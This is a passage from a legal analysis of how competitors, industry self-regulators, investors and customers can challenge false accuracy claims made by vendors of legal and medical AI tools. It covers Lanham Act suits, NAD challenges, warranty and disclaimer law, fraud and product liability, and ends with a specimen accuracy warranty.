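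Proof of the second element depends on whether the statement is literally false or only misleading. A statement is literally false if its meaning is clear and untrue, and courts then usually presume that it deceived buyers. "Every answer includes verifiable citations" would be literally false if some answers had none. If buyers could reasonably take a statement in two ways, the competitor has to show how they understood it, usually with a survey. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a dispute over antacids, a federal appeals court accepted a survey in which the advertising misled 15% of respondents.

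A competitor cannot normally win just by showing that the vendor never tested its claim. The court in *Novartis* held, as an exception, that a judge may treat a completely unsubstantiated claim as false without further evidence. But most vendors can produce some kind of test, and the ruling binds only the federal courts in three states and the US Virgin Islands.

Establishment claims, which state or imply that tests prove something, are easier to attack. The competitor can show either that the tests were too unreliable or that they did not prove what was advertised. *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992) is an example of the second. Quaker State advertised that tests proved its motor oil gave better protection when an engine started. The tests showed that the oil reached engine parts faster, but not that the engines suffered less wear. A legal AI vendor would have the same problem if it tested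 only whether its citations linked to real cases and then advertised that tests had proved its answers accurate.

Finding weaknesses in a study may not be enough to stop a competitor from advertising it, though. Johnson & Johnson publicised an observational study that reported a roughly 50% lower risk of death for patients on its prostate cancer drug than for those on Bayer's. Bayer alleged severe flaws in the method and asked a New York federal court to stop the advertising before trial. The court refused in April 2026 (Tushnet, 2026, *Bayer can't enjoin J&J's cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes*). A vendor with a mediocre but honest benchmark might therefore keep advertising it for years while a competitor's experts dispute how it was graded.

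### How courts separate puffery from fact

A court treats a statement as puffery if it is so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. A specific, measurable statement is a factual claim. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute between sellers of grass seed, a federal appeals court held that "Less is More" was puffery on its own but that "50% Less Mowing" was a factual claim. By that standard, "95%+ accuracy rates" and "100% hallucination-free" are clearly factual claims.

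Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), another appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became misleading once Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Customers could then take "better" as a conclusion from those comparisons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) similarly warns advertisers that measurable performance claims can turn nearby puffery into a factual claim of superiority. The slogan "The most trusted all-in-one AI solution" is probably safe alone, but less so beside an accuracy percentage.

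Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the slogan affected what people bought. A competitor suing an AI vendor would also need evidence that the accuracy claim affected purchases, although a law firm buying research software surely cares more about its accuracy than a diner cares about a slogan.

### Who can sue

The U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) prevents customers from recovering under the Lanham Act, although Magesh and colleagues suggest that they may be able to. Lexmark made printers, and some of its toner cartridges contained a microchip that disabled them once they were empty. Static Control sold parts, including a chip that mimicked Lexmark's, to companies that refilled cartridges, according to a summary by the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center. Static Control accused Lexmark of damaging its business with false statements.

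Static Control did not compete directly with Lexmark, but the Court let it sue. The Court's test, quoted in Tushnet's *We all stand* (2014), requires "an injury to a commercial interest in sales or business reputation" that the misrepresentation proximately caused. A buyer who gets a bad product does not have that kind of injury, and the Court said the same of a business that a supplier misled into buying an inferior product. A law firm that bought a research tool because of a false accuracy claim is in that position. Lower courts had already agreed that individual consumers could not sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Clears District Court Jam Over Test for Standing* (2014). Customers have to rely on state law or their contracts instead.

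A law firm could still sue an AI vendor as a competitor, but it would need evidence that the vendor's product had taken its clients. MillerKing, a small Illinois firm, sued DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer" advertising, and a federal court dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown any concrete harm, such as a lost client. Software companies that sell to the same customers should find it easier to show harm. In January 2026 a California federal court ruled that ChowNow, which sells online ordering systems to restaurants, had alleged enough harm to sue its competitor Owner.com, although it dismissed some of the claims (Bloomberg Government's *ChowNow's False Advertising Claims Against Rival Move Forward* (2026)).

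### A suit over "hallucination-free citations"

Suppose Brightlaw, an invented company, advertises "hallucination-free citations", and its competitor Northcite sues. Northcite's experts check 1,000 citations from Brightlaw's answers. Every cited case exists, but for 80 of the citations, or 8%, the case does not support the sentence it is cited for.

Northcite will first argue that the phrase is literally false because lawyers cite cases to support a point. Brightlaw will reply that a hallucinated citation is an invented one, as in the well-known ChatGPT cases. Both readings seem reasonable, so Northcite probably needs a survey. Northcite shows 200 lawyers the real advertisement and another 200 a version that says only "citations". In the first group, 45% say the advertisement promises cases that support the answer, compared with 20% in the second. Some lawyers would expect supporting cases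 from any legal product, so the 25-point difference estimates the effect of "hallucination-free".

| Northcite must show | Its evidence | Brightlaw's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misleads | The 80 unsupported citations and the survey | The website defines a hallucination as an invented case, and Northcite chose unusual questions |
| The claim matters to buyers | Brightlaw's sales research and emails from law firms | Lawyers must check every citation anyway |
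| The claim harmed Northcite | Two firms that switched and mentioned the claim | They switched because of the price, and many other vendors compete |

Northcite would have a good case on the first two points. Brightlaw's argument that lawyers must check citations is weak, because firms pay for such tools to reduce checking. The third point is the hardest. To recover money for lost sales, Northcite has to show that this claim caused them, rather than a better interface or a discount. For an injunction, it only has to show that harm is likely. An injunction requires irreparable harm, but since 2020 the act has required courts to presume it once a plaintiff proves a violation. However, an injunction might only make Brightlaw change the phrase to "citations to real cases".

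If one of the 1,000 cases did not exist, the claim would be literally false on Brightlaw's reading, and Northcite would have much less need for the survey. If Brightlaw had written "tests prove our citations are hallucination-free", Northcite could demand the test report and might find that Brightlaw had checked only whether the links opened.

Northcite can demand such documents because federal courts allow discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. It first has to file a complaint detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss, and recent suits over weight-loss drugs have had mixed results at that stage. Novo Nordisk sued Zealthy, which had advertised that medications with the ingredient semaglutide "are FDA-approved" while selling compounded versions, which pharmacies mix themselves. The court held that Novo had failed to state a claim (Tushnet, 2026, *Novo struggles once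 again to allege deception by sellers of compounded drugs*). A court also dismissed Eli Lilly's first complaint against another seller, Mochi Health, but let the advertising claims in its second go ahead (Tushnet, 2026, *compounding pharmacies lose a round with Lilly on personalized medicine*). Northcite would be wise to put its 80 examples in the first complaint.

### How a challenge at the National Advertising Division works

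The advertising industry founded NAD in 1971. NAD is part of the non-profit BBB National Programs and has no government powers. Its rules, set out in BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), cover national advertising to professionals and businesses as well as to consumers.

Almost anyone can file a challenge with NAD, including customers who cannot sue under the Lanham Act, such as a law firm or hospital that bought the product. But a law firm cannot file on behalf of a client it refuses to name. NAD also won't take a claim that is already before a court or under an FTC order, so it could not review Workado's accuracy claims for its AI detector. It can decline a case that is too technical for it to analyse meaningfully, so it might turn down a dispute about how to grade legal answers.

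A standard case runs as follows:

1. The challenger files up to 20 pages and pays between $8,000 and $48,000, depending on its revenue and whether it belongs to the organisation's partner programme.
2. The advertiser has 15 business days to answer with its evidence.
3. The challenger has 10 business days to reply, and the advertiser then has 10 for a final response.
4. NAD may meet the parties within the next 15 business days, and decides within 20 business days after that.

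These deadlines add up to 70 business days, or about 14 weeks, but a lawyer on BakerHostetler's advertising law podcast, *AD Nauseam* (2026), estimates that a full case takes around six months. A fast track for a single simple issue takes 20 business days. It would suit a claim that every answer contains a citation, but probably not a claim of 95% accuracy, because NAD would have to examine the test.

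The advertiser carries the burden of proof, as it effectively does before the FTC. Brightlaw would have to produce a test that supported "hallucination-free citations" in every way a reasonable lawyer might understand the phrase. Northcite would not have to show that 8% of Brightlaw's citations were unsupported, although BakerHostetler advises challengers to submit whatever evidence they have.

NAD proceedings have no discovery, so Brightlaw could choose which tests to submit and withhold unfavourable results. It could also ask NAD to keep proprietary data from Northcite if it provided a full summary. But NAD may give little weight to evidence that the challenger cannot properly answer, and it has recently decided several cases against advertisers because it could not judge whether their tests were valid. A vendor that submits a one-page summary of an internal benchmark therefore risks losing.

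If NAD finds a claim unsupported, it recommends that the advertiser change or drop it. The advertiser can comply, appeal to a review board or refuse. If it refuses, NAD refers the matter to the FTC or another agency. NAD awards no damages, and the winner may not advertise its victory. BakerHostetler describes a case in which NAD excluded a challenger from the appeal after it sent the decision to important customers during negotiations over shelf space.

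Advertisers reviewed by the National Advertising Division (NAD) usually have to modify or drop at least some of their claims. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 92 cases, excluding compliance checks, referrals and administrative closures. The advertiser modified or dropped the claims in 58 cases and kept some of them in 28. NAD found the advertising fully substantiated in only 6. Companies presumably challenge the weakest claims they can find, so these figures are a poor guide to advertising in general. None of the cases closed that year came from a consumer.

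NAD expects advertisers to remove discontinued claims from old social media posts too. Anyone can report a failure to comply, currently without a fee. Such reports would be useful against legal AI vendors, whose old slogans have remained on regional websites and sign-on pages.

### What NAD has decided about AI performance

NAD's decision on SafelyYou, which sells cameras and software that detect falls in care homes, came closest to addressing an ordinary accuracy claim. NAD opened the case itself. In August 2026 it accepted the company's figure of "over 99% accuracy" in detecting falls, but told SafelyYou to disclose that the figure came from a single study (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026)). It also accepted the claim of "only one false alarm per sensor every two years". A buyer needs both figures because a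 system could catch 99% of falls by raising alarms constantly. At the advertised rate, a home with 100 sensors would have about one false alarm a week.

SafelyYou did less well with the broad claim that its product was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". According to *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, the company had data on more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities, but said in its own report that the data could not support conclusions about cause. NAD nevertheless accepted the claim that the system was "proven" to reduce falls by 40% in the communities it serves. Kilpatrick thinks this claim survived because SafelyYou limited it to its own customers. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the company's report, because falls in those communities might have decreased for other reasons.

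NAD also told SafelyYou to stop promising "industry-leading capabilities and reliability", because the company had no reliable comparison with competitors. A court might well have called the phrase puffery, but NAD may object to similar claims by legal AI vendors that describe themselves as leaders.

Microsoft advertised that 67% of users of its Copilot assistant said they were more productive after 6 weeks, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10 weeks. In June 2025 NAD found that the study measured perceived productivity and was not suitable evidence for an objective claim about productivity (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025)). By the same reasoning, a survey in which doctors call a scribe's notes accurate would not support a claim that the notes are accurate.

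A vendor can also imply a level of performance without giving a figure. Horizon Brands advertised "Laugh Detection" and "Cry Detection" for a baby monitor, and its internal tests found average accuracy of about 89% and 78%. BBB National Programs (2025) reports that NAD considered the tests too limited to support the claims in context. NAD recommended that the company clearly disclose the limits, such as how far the camera could be from the child.

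Dorel fared better in March 2026 with a bassinet that uses AI to suggest why a baby is crying. It supplied peer-reviewed research on the model and evidence of how the technology performed in its own devices, and NAD found the claim supported (BBB National Programs' *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel's AI-Related Claims Supported* (2026)). The wording helped because Dorel promised only to say what the baby "might be" feeling. Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims* emphasises that companies need to prove the technology works in the product they sell. A benchmark score for the underlying language model would therefore not be enough for a legal vendor.

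Other companies avoid a ruling by giving up the claim. Kami Vision had advertised that its camera detected falls with very high accuracy, but agreed to drop the claim during NAD's inquiry (BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (2026)). So NAD never decided whether the claim was true.

### Investors

Investors have sued over claims about what AI products could do, but to win over a wrong accuracy figure they must also prove that the company knew it was wrong or was reckless, and that they suffered a loss. In 2023 a federal court in Ohio allowed investors in Upstart, whose AI model assesses borrowers, to pursue claims that the company had overstated how well the model could respond to changes in the economy. The court dismissed some vaguer praise as puffery.

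The government can bring similar cases. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, settled with Presto Automation over an AI product that took drive-through orders. Presto had said that the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Presto paid no penalty. A legal AI vendor could mislead in a similar way if it credited its software with accuracy that actually came from staff who corrected the answers.

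Many investor suits that mention AI are about how a company uses it. In one against CVS, a New York judge allowed investors to proceed with claims that the company had told "actionable half-truths" about the effects of its AI use (Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*).

Investors would find it hard to win a suit over a hallucination rate against Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis's parent, RELX. Both companies sell many other products, so a correction to one product's error rate might barely move their share prices. A company that depends on a single AI product would be more exposed to such a suit, particularly if its internal tests contradicted its advertising.

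### Why established vendors seldom sue each other over accuracy

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters do not appear to have sued each other over an accuracy claim, even though Magesh and colleagues gave each of them evidence against the other. Both companies are willing to sue over other matters. Thomson Reuters, for example, sued the legal AI start-up Ross Intelligence for copyright infringement in 2020. Companies rarely explain why they did not sue, so the reasons that follow are inferences.

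The most likely reason is that each company has too much to lose. A vendor that sued would probably face a counterclaim about its own advertising, and discovery could expose its internal error rates to a competitor and perhaps to the public. Both publishers had made broad claims about hallucinations, and both did badly enough in the Stanford tests to make a trial embarrassing. LexisNexis instead advertised that it had beaten a Thomson Reuters product, which was much cheaper than suing.

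Vendors replace their models and rewrite their slogans faster than courts decide cases, so an injunction could come after the vendor has dropped the claim. NAD is quicker, and Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid more costly litigation. But a vendor that files a challenge risks being challenged in return and cannot use a win in its marketing.

A company that publishes a competitor's errors risks being sued. DoubleVerify, which helps advertisers avoid paying for views by bots, sued a competitor over a report on DoubleVerify's failures. DoubleVerify alleged that at least 62 of the report's 115 screenshots had no apparent connection to its customers. The court let most of the disparagement claims proceed (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*). A legal vendor that published tests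 of a competitor's product would need to be sure of every example.

Newer medical AI companies have been more willing to go to court. Doximity accused OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims, and each company accused the other of corporate espionage and defamation (HealthExec, *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*). They settled in October 2026, so no jury will decide whether OpenEvidence's advertising was false (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

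## What a customer can claim under the contract

A customer who sues over a false accuracy claim has to identify a promise, show that it became part of the bargain, overcome the disclaimer, and prove breach and loss. The disclaimer is usually the hardest part. LexisNexis and OpenEvidence provide their AI products "as is", and Thomson Reuters promises only that its services match their documentation. No US court appears to have decided a customer's accuracy claim against a specialised legal or medical AI vendor. A buyer with any bargaining power should therefore get a written accuracy warranty before signing.

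### Finding a promise

The main US rules on warranties are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on sales that every state except Louisiana has adopted. Under section 2-313, a seller makes an express warranty in any of three ways:

- It states a fact or makes a promise about the goods.
- It describes them.
- It shows the buyer a sample or model.

The statement, description or sample must also become "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller does not have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Opinion and praise do not create a warranty, which is similar to how advertising law treats puffery.

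When Thomson Reuters (2026) launched a new version of CoCounsel Legal in August, it wrote that "every output remains grounded in verified, traceable legal authority". That is a statement of fact, and a single output with no authority behind it would disprove it. In the same announcement, the company wrote that the product was engineered to work "at the level of a senior associate", which a court would probably treat as praise. A sponsored article in Above the Law (2024) said that CoCounsel "draws its output only from verified content". This is also a statement of fact, but it covers only the sources CoCounsel uses, not whether its answers represent them accurately.

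Thomson Reuters (2026) went further in May, when it announced a standard called "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which it said it delivers through CoCounsel. Under the standard, a system that reaches its limits must bring in a professional "rather than generating an output that overstates its reliability". A customer could argue that every confident wrong answer breaks that promise. Thomson Reuters would reply that it was describing a design principle.

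Under the official comments to the UCC, a seller's factual statements during bargaining are presumed to be part of the deal unless the seller shows otherwise. New York law, which governs both large legal publishers' US terms, is less favourable to buyers. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* (1990), a dispute over the sale of a magazine business, the state's highest court held that a buyer must have believed it was buying the seller's promise that a warranty was true, even if it doubted that the warranty was true. A law firm that first read the advertisement after signing would struggle to show this.

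LLRX quotes a lawyer who, explaining false citations, wrote that the vendor Eve had "made several presentations to my law firm" and described safeguards "to minimize hallucinations". But a promise to minimise errors is hard to break. LLRX also mentions an attorney who told a court they had relied on LexisNexis's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The attorney said this as an excuse rather than in a lawsuit against LexisNexis, and was fined $3,500.

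### Implied warranties, and whether online software is "goods"

The UCC adds two warranties that apply even if the seller doesn't state them. The warranty of merchantability, in section 2-314, requires a merchant's goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes and to pass without objection in the trade. Section 2-315 requires goods to suit the buyer's particular purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment to choose them.

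A merchantability claim would be difficult to make against legal AI because the trade has no accepted error rate. If competing tools all get about 15% of answers wrong, a tool that does the same arguably passes without objection in the trade. A claim under the warranty of fitness is more promising. If a firm tells a salesperson that it needs reliable surveys of all 50 states' laws, and the salesperson recommends a product that cannot produce them, the firm may have a claim.

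Article 2 applies only to goods, which it defines as movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software could qualify, comparing it to a musical performance that becomes a good when recorded on a disc. A customer of an online research tool uses a system on the vendor's computers without receiving a copy, and courts have often treated such contracts as contracts for services. Customers can argue that a program does the same job wherever it runs, so they should not lose their warranties because the vendor changed the delivery method. I expect vendors to win this point more often than not, because their contracts grant a right of access and call the product a "service" throughout.

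If a court decides that the product is a service, the customer can still enforce an express promise as an ordinary contract term, but will usually lose the implied warranties. In *Milau Associates v. North Avenue Development* (1977), a case about a burst sprinkler pipe, New York's highest court refused to imply a warranty of fitness into a contract that was mainly for services. The customer could expect reasonable care, but not a perfect result.

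### The vendors' terms beside their advertising

The table compares three vendors' advertising with their standard US terms. The LexisNexis terms took effect on June 5, 2026, the OpenEvidence terms date from May 2025, and the Thomson Reuters terms date from November 2023. Thomson Reuters' *Customer Contracting Hub* (2026) lists an update on September 1, 2026, so a customer should check each Thomson Reuters clause against the new text.

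| | LexisNexis | Thomson Reuters | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | "Reduced citation and review risk" | Every output "grounded in verified, traceable legal authority" | "A trusted partner, woven into the high-stakes moments" |
| Promise about quality | None; "as is" | The service will materially match its documentation | None; "as is" |
| Earlier statements | The agreement replaces them | The agreement replaces them, and the customer says it did not rely on them | The agreement replaces them, and the user accepts that there were none |
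| Most a customer can recover | Its direct loss or 12 months' payments, whichever is less | 12 months' charges, with no cap for fraud | $100 for all claims together |

LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) warn that "AI systems may not be accurate or error-free" and make users responsible for verifying the information. The customer also agrees to "assume all risks and liabilities in relying on the Online Services". A month earlier, LexisNexis (2026) had told customers that its new release would reduce their citation risk, partly through Shepard's Verify. This check confirms that a cited authority exists, but LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) infers that it cannot confirm that the authority supports the point. A customer would most want a remedy when a cited authority exists but does not support the point.

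Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) contain a warranty that its online services will materially conform to any accompanying documentation. Documentation is defined to include materials "provided by us regarding the capabilities, operation, and use of our Services". A customer could argue that this covers a training guide or product sheet with an accuracy figure. Thomson Reuters would answer that a sales document does not "accompany" the service, and that elsewhere in the terms it refuses to promise freedom from inaccuracies. Even if the customer won, its only remedy under this warranty would be repair or replacement at no charge.

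Two documents from January 2026 give Thomson Reuters a further defence. Its *AI Usage Policy* (2026) forbids customers to use output to help give legal advice unless a qualified professional reviews it first. If a lawyer files an unreviewed draft, the customer has broken the contract, and the warranty excludes problems caused by ignoring instructions. Its *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) contain no accuracy promise and rank the usage policy above the customer's order form. Thomson Reuters can change that policy by posting a new version, so a customer that negotiates a warranty in the order form should also state there that the warranty overrides the policy.

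OpenEvidence is free to doctors, which makes a warranty claim even harder because Article 2 defines a sale as a transfer for a price. OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) describe the content as educational and expressly disclaim its accuracy, correctness and completeness. Users must sue within a year. They also acknowledge that OpenEvidence has made no representations about the content, although OpenEvidence (2026) quotes its chief executive calling AI a "trusted partner" to doctors. The company's best-known accuracy figure, a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, would not help a claim much. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*, the chief executive said it was "strictly applicable" to helping future doctors prepare for the exam.

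Other vendors' terms are similar. EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions*, which cover another medical reference service, disclaim any warranty that the information, including what its AI generates, is accurate.

### When a disclaimer works

A vendor can easily exclude the implied warranties. Under section 2-316, the words "as is" normally do this, and so does a conspicuous clause that mentions merchantability. Express warranties are harder to disclaim. Under section 2-316(1), courts must read a promise and a disclaimer as consistent where that is reasonable, and ignore the disclaimer where it is not. A promise of 95% accuracy is consistent with a warning that the tool makes mistakes, because the promise allows for some. But a promise that the tool is "100% hallucination-free", at least if read broadly, contradicts a warning that it "may not be accurate",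 so the promise should prevail.

*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) relies on this rule to argue that disclaimers in terms of service cannot defeat vendors' marketing claims about reliability. I think this overstates the customer's position. Section 2-316(1) is subject to the parol evidence rule, which stops a party from using earlier statements to contradict a final written contract. If the contract also says it is the entire agreement, a court will usually exclude even earlier promises that add to it without contradicting it. The accuracy claim then does not become a term, so the customer has no express warranty for section 2-316(1) to protect.

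The argument is much stronger when the promise is in the contract. A customer can attach the vendor's accuracy statement to the order form, or copy it into the answers to a procurement questionnaire and make those answers part of the agreement. The statement then overrides the disclaimer wherever the two conflict, unless the vendor has negotiated a different order of priority. Including the statement only in a purchase order is not enough, because both legal publishers' terms exclude conditions that appear only in the customer's own forms.

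The vendor may also argue that the customer knew the accuracy claim was untrue. In *Galli v. Metz* (1992), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that a buyer who closes a deal after the seller discloses that a warranty is untrue generally gives up the claim, unless the buyer expressly preserves its rights. Thomson Reuters (2025) says each of its products tells users to have a person verify all AI results. That warning discloses that errors happen, but not that an advertised error rate of, say, 5% is really 15%, so it should not defeat a claim about the rate.

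### Proving breach and loss

A customer can prove breach of an absolute promise with one counterexample. To prove breach of a promised rate, the customer needs a sample of answers and an agreed definition of an error, which the advertisement probably did not supply. LexisNexis bans automated queries, so its customers would also have to gather their evidence by hand. If Article 2 applies, the customer must notify the seller of the breach within a reasonable time or lose its remedy. LexisNexis requires such a notice to have "urgent" in its subject line.

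The usual measure of direct loss is the difference between the product's value as promised and its value as delivered. For example, a firm might pay $120,000 a year for a research tool that would be worth that price if it were as accurate as promised. If the tool is worth only $70,000 because lawyers have to recheck every answer, the direct loss is $50,000. If the firm also loses a client worth $400,000 in fees after filing a brief with a false citation, that is consequential loss, which both legal publishers' terms exclude. Even if the firm proved an enforceable promise, it could expect to recover only $50,000 of its $450,000 loss.

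A cap of 12 months' fees can also be smaller than it sounds. The LexisNexis cap counts what the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim arose. A firm that pays monthly and finds the problem in its third month may have paid only $30,000. Under the UCC, a warranty claim normally arises on delivery, when the firm may have paid nothing. Thomson Reuters avoids this problem by multiplying a new customer's average monthly charge by 12.

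Customers can sometimes defeat these limits. Section 2-719 lets a buyer use the UCC's ordinary remedies if the contract's only remedy "fails of its essential purpose", for example because the vendor keeps promising a repair that never works. That could help a Thomson Reuters customer whose tool keeps misreading cases after several updates. Many courts, however, treat the exclusion of consequential loss as a separate clause that still applies when that remedy fails, and few would call it unconscionable in a contract between businesses.

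### Fraud and negligent misrepresentation

A customer's main way around a disclaimer is to prove fraud. The customer must show that the vendor stated a material fact that was false, knew this or did not care whether it was true, and meant the customer to rely on it. The customer must also have justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result. New York requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary contract case. A fraud claim would be strong against a vendor that advertised 95% accuracy after its own test had found 80%, but probably weak against one that honestly trusted a bad test.

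In New York, a clause making the contract the entire agreement does not normally bar a fraud claim, but a clause in which the customer denies relying on a particular kind of statement can. In *Danann Realty v. Harris* (1959), the buyer of a lease claimed that the seller had lied about the building's expenses, but lost because the buyer had agreed in the contract that it was not relying on any statement about expenses. Courts generally expect the clause to cover the subject of the alleged lie, and they may disregard it if only the seller could have known the truth.

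The two legal publishers' terms leave different gaps in their protection against claims. Thomson Reuters' terms make the customer deny relying on any statement outside the contract, but the denial does not mention accuracy figures specifically, and the liability cap does not apply to fraud. LexisNexis's entire-agreement clause contains no denial of reliance, but its cap has no exception for fraud. A court might refuse to apply that cap to deliberate deception. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), where an alarm company had failed to report a fire, New York's highest court held that a contract could not shield a company from liability for gross negligence, let alone intentional wrongdoing.

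A vendor accused of fraud might argue that the customer could have tested the product during a free trial. This argument is reasonable if the vendor claimed 90% accuracy, but not if it claimed fewer than one error in 100,000, because no customer could check that in a trial. Whether a lawyer or doctor may reasonably rely on a vendor's figure also depends on their professional duties, which the next section covers.

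A vendor is liable for negligent misrepresentation if it carelessly gave false information and the customer justifiably relied on it, even if the vendor was honest. New York also requires a special relationship between the parties, which an ordinary arm's-length sale does not create. The state's highest court held in *Kimmell v. Schaefer* (1996) that unique expertise can help to establish one. In that case, a finance executive had personally vouched for misleading projections. A vendor whose specialists advised a hospital for months on which scribe was safe would be more likely to be liable than one that only made claims on a web page.

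### Charts, mushrooms and purely financial loss

A customer might instead argue that the tool is a defective product. Strict product liability does not depend on a contract or on proof of carelessness, and courts have applied it to one kind of professional information. Jeppesen, a publisher of aeronautical charts, lost several cases after fatal crashes:

- In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the data on the chart were correct, but it showed two views of the approach to Las Vegas at different scales that looked the same.
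- In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the chart wrongly indicated that an airport had a full instrument landing system.
- In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart accurately reproduced a dangerous approach procedure that the government had designed.

The courts treated the charts as products because Jeppesen mass-produced them for pilots to use as tools. *Brocklesby* is the most relevant to AI because, on its reasoning, a legal vendor that builds on another company's language model could not escape liability by blaming the model.

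The federal appeals court that had decided *Aetna* and *Brocklesby* treated books differently from charts in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the ideas in a book. It compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

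A legal research assistant has features of both. Professionals use it as a tool for a technical task, and the vendor sells everyone the same system. But it writes new prose about the law for each question, whereas every pilot who bought a Jeppesen chart got the same chart. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let claims over a companion chatbot proceed as product claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. On that approach, a broken citation check looks like a product defect, but a plausible misreading of a judgment is harder to classify.

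Austin Litle and colleagues would hold legal AI vendors strictly liable if they choose a generative design when a workable alternative would fabricate nothing. They predict such a verdict within five years. An alternative that only copied passages from real judgments would invent no quotations, but it could still select the wrong judgment.

The bigger obstacle for a law firm is the economic loss rule. The US Supreme Court applied it in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), holding that companies which had chartered ships with faulty turbines could not sue the manufacturer in tort because the turbines had damaged only themselves. Most states have a similar rule for commercial products, so buyers must rely on their contracts when they lose money on a bad product that injures nobody and damages no other property. People died in the Jeppesen crashes, whereas a law firm that loses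 a client because of a false citation has suffered only a financial loss. Its tort claim would probably fail even if the court called the software a product. An injured patient would not face this problem. Fraud is generally an exception to the rule, and in many states so is negligent misrepresentation.

### Customer suits so far

The closest example of a customer suing a specialised AI vendor over accuracy may be a proposed class action against DoNotPay, which a subscriber filed in California in 2023. The subscriber complained that the company's "robot lawyer" had produced substandard documents. The case does not seem to have led to a ruling on whether the advertising was true. No law firm or hospital appears to have filed a similar suit over a professional product.

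At least one lawyer had an obvious reason to consider a contract claim. In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a court-appointed lawyer from a criminal appeal and denied the lawyer's fee. According to Austin Litle and colleagues, the lawyer had admitted that CoCounsel fabricated quotations and misrepresented holdings. They report that Thomson Reuters, CoCounsel's vendor, was not named in any proceeding. If the lawyer had claimed the lost fee from the company, it could have argued that the fee was lost profit, which its 2023 terms exclude.

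Two pending cases concern ChatGPT, a general product. In one, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) reports that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI on March 4, 2026, after defending itself against two frivolous suits by a person who had relied on ChatGPT for legal advice and documents. Nippon was not the customer, so OpenAI's terms of use may not bind it. On May 18, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and the court had not ruled when the security company JetStream reviewed the case.

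In the other case, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports the allegation that inaccurate medical advice delayed treatment until the pastor had a massive pulmonary embolism. The economic loss rule should not block this claim because it involves a physical injury. The court does not appear to have issued a decision.

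### A specimen accuracy warranty

A customer can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on the definition, test and remedy in advance. Here is a warranty for ExampleLaw Research, the invented product whose measured error rate was about 10%:

> 1. In each six-month period, no more than 10% of the answers that ExampleLaw Research gives the Customer will be wrong. It will answer at least 90% of the Customer's questions on US law, excluding tax and immigration.
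> 2. An answer is wrong if it misstates the law on a point that could change what a lawyer does, or omits an exception that would change the result. It is also wrong if it cites a source that does not exist, does not apply, is no longer good law or does not support the statement. Graders will judge each answer as the product gave it, by the law on that date.
> 3. After each period, an independent tester acceptable to both parties will draw 200 answers at random from the Customer's log. Two lawyers will grade each answer separately, and a third will settle disagreements.
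> 4. If 28 or more answers are wrong, ExampleLaw has breached this warranty. If 21 to 27 are wrong, the Customer may require one more test on 200 different answers from the same period, and 28 or more wrong answers in that test are also a breach.
> 5. ExampleLaw will keep a log of questions, answers and product versions for two years, and will give the tester its own accuracy tests of those versions. The Customer and the tester may use automated tools to run the tests. Both will keep the questions confidential. ExampleLaw will pay for the tests if it is in breach. Otherwise, the parties will share the cost.
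> 6. After a breach, ExampleLaw will refund half the fees for the period and pay the reasonable cost of rechecking work that relied on the product, up to $100,000. The Customer may end the contract within 60 days and recover any fees paid for the remaining term.
> 7. This warranty prevails over every other term, including usage policies, disclaimers, entire-agreement clauses and liability caps. ExampleLaw may change it only with the Customer's signature.

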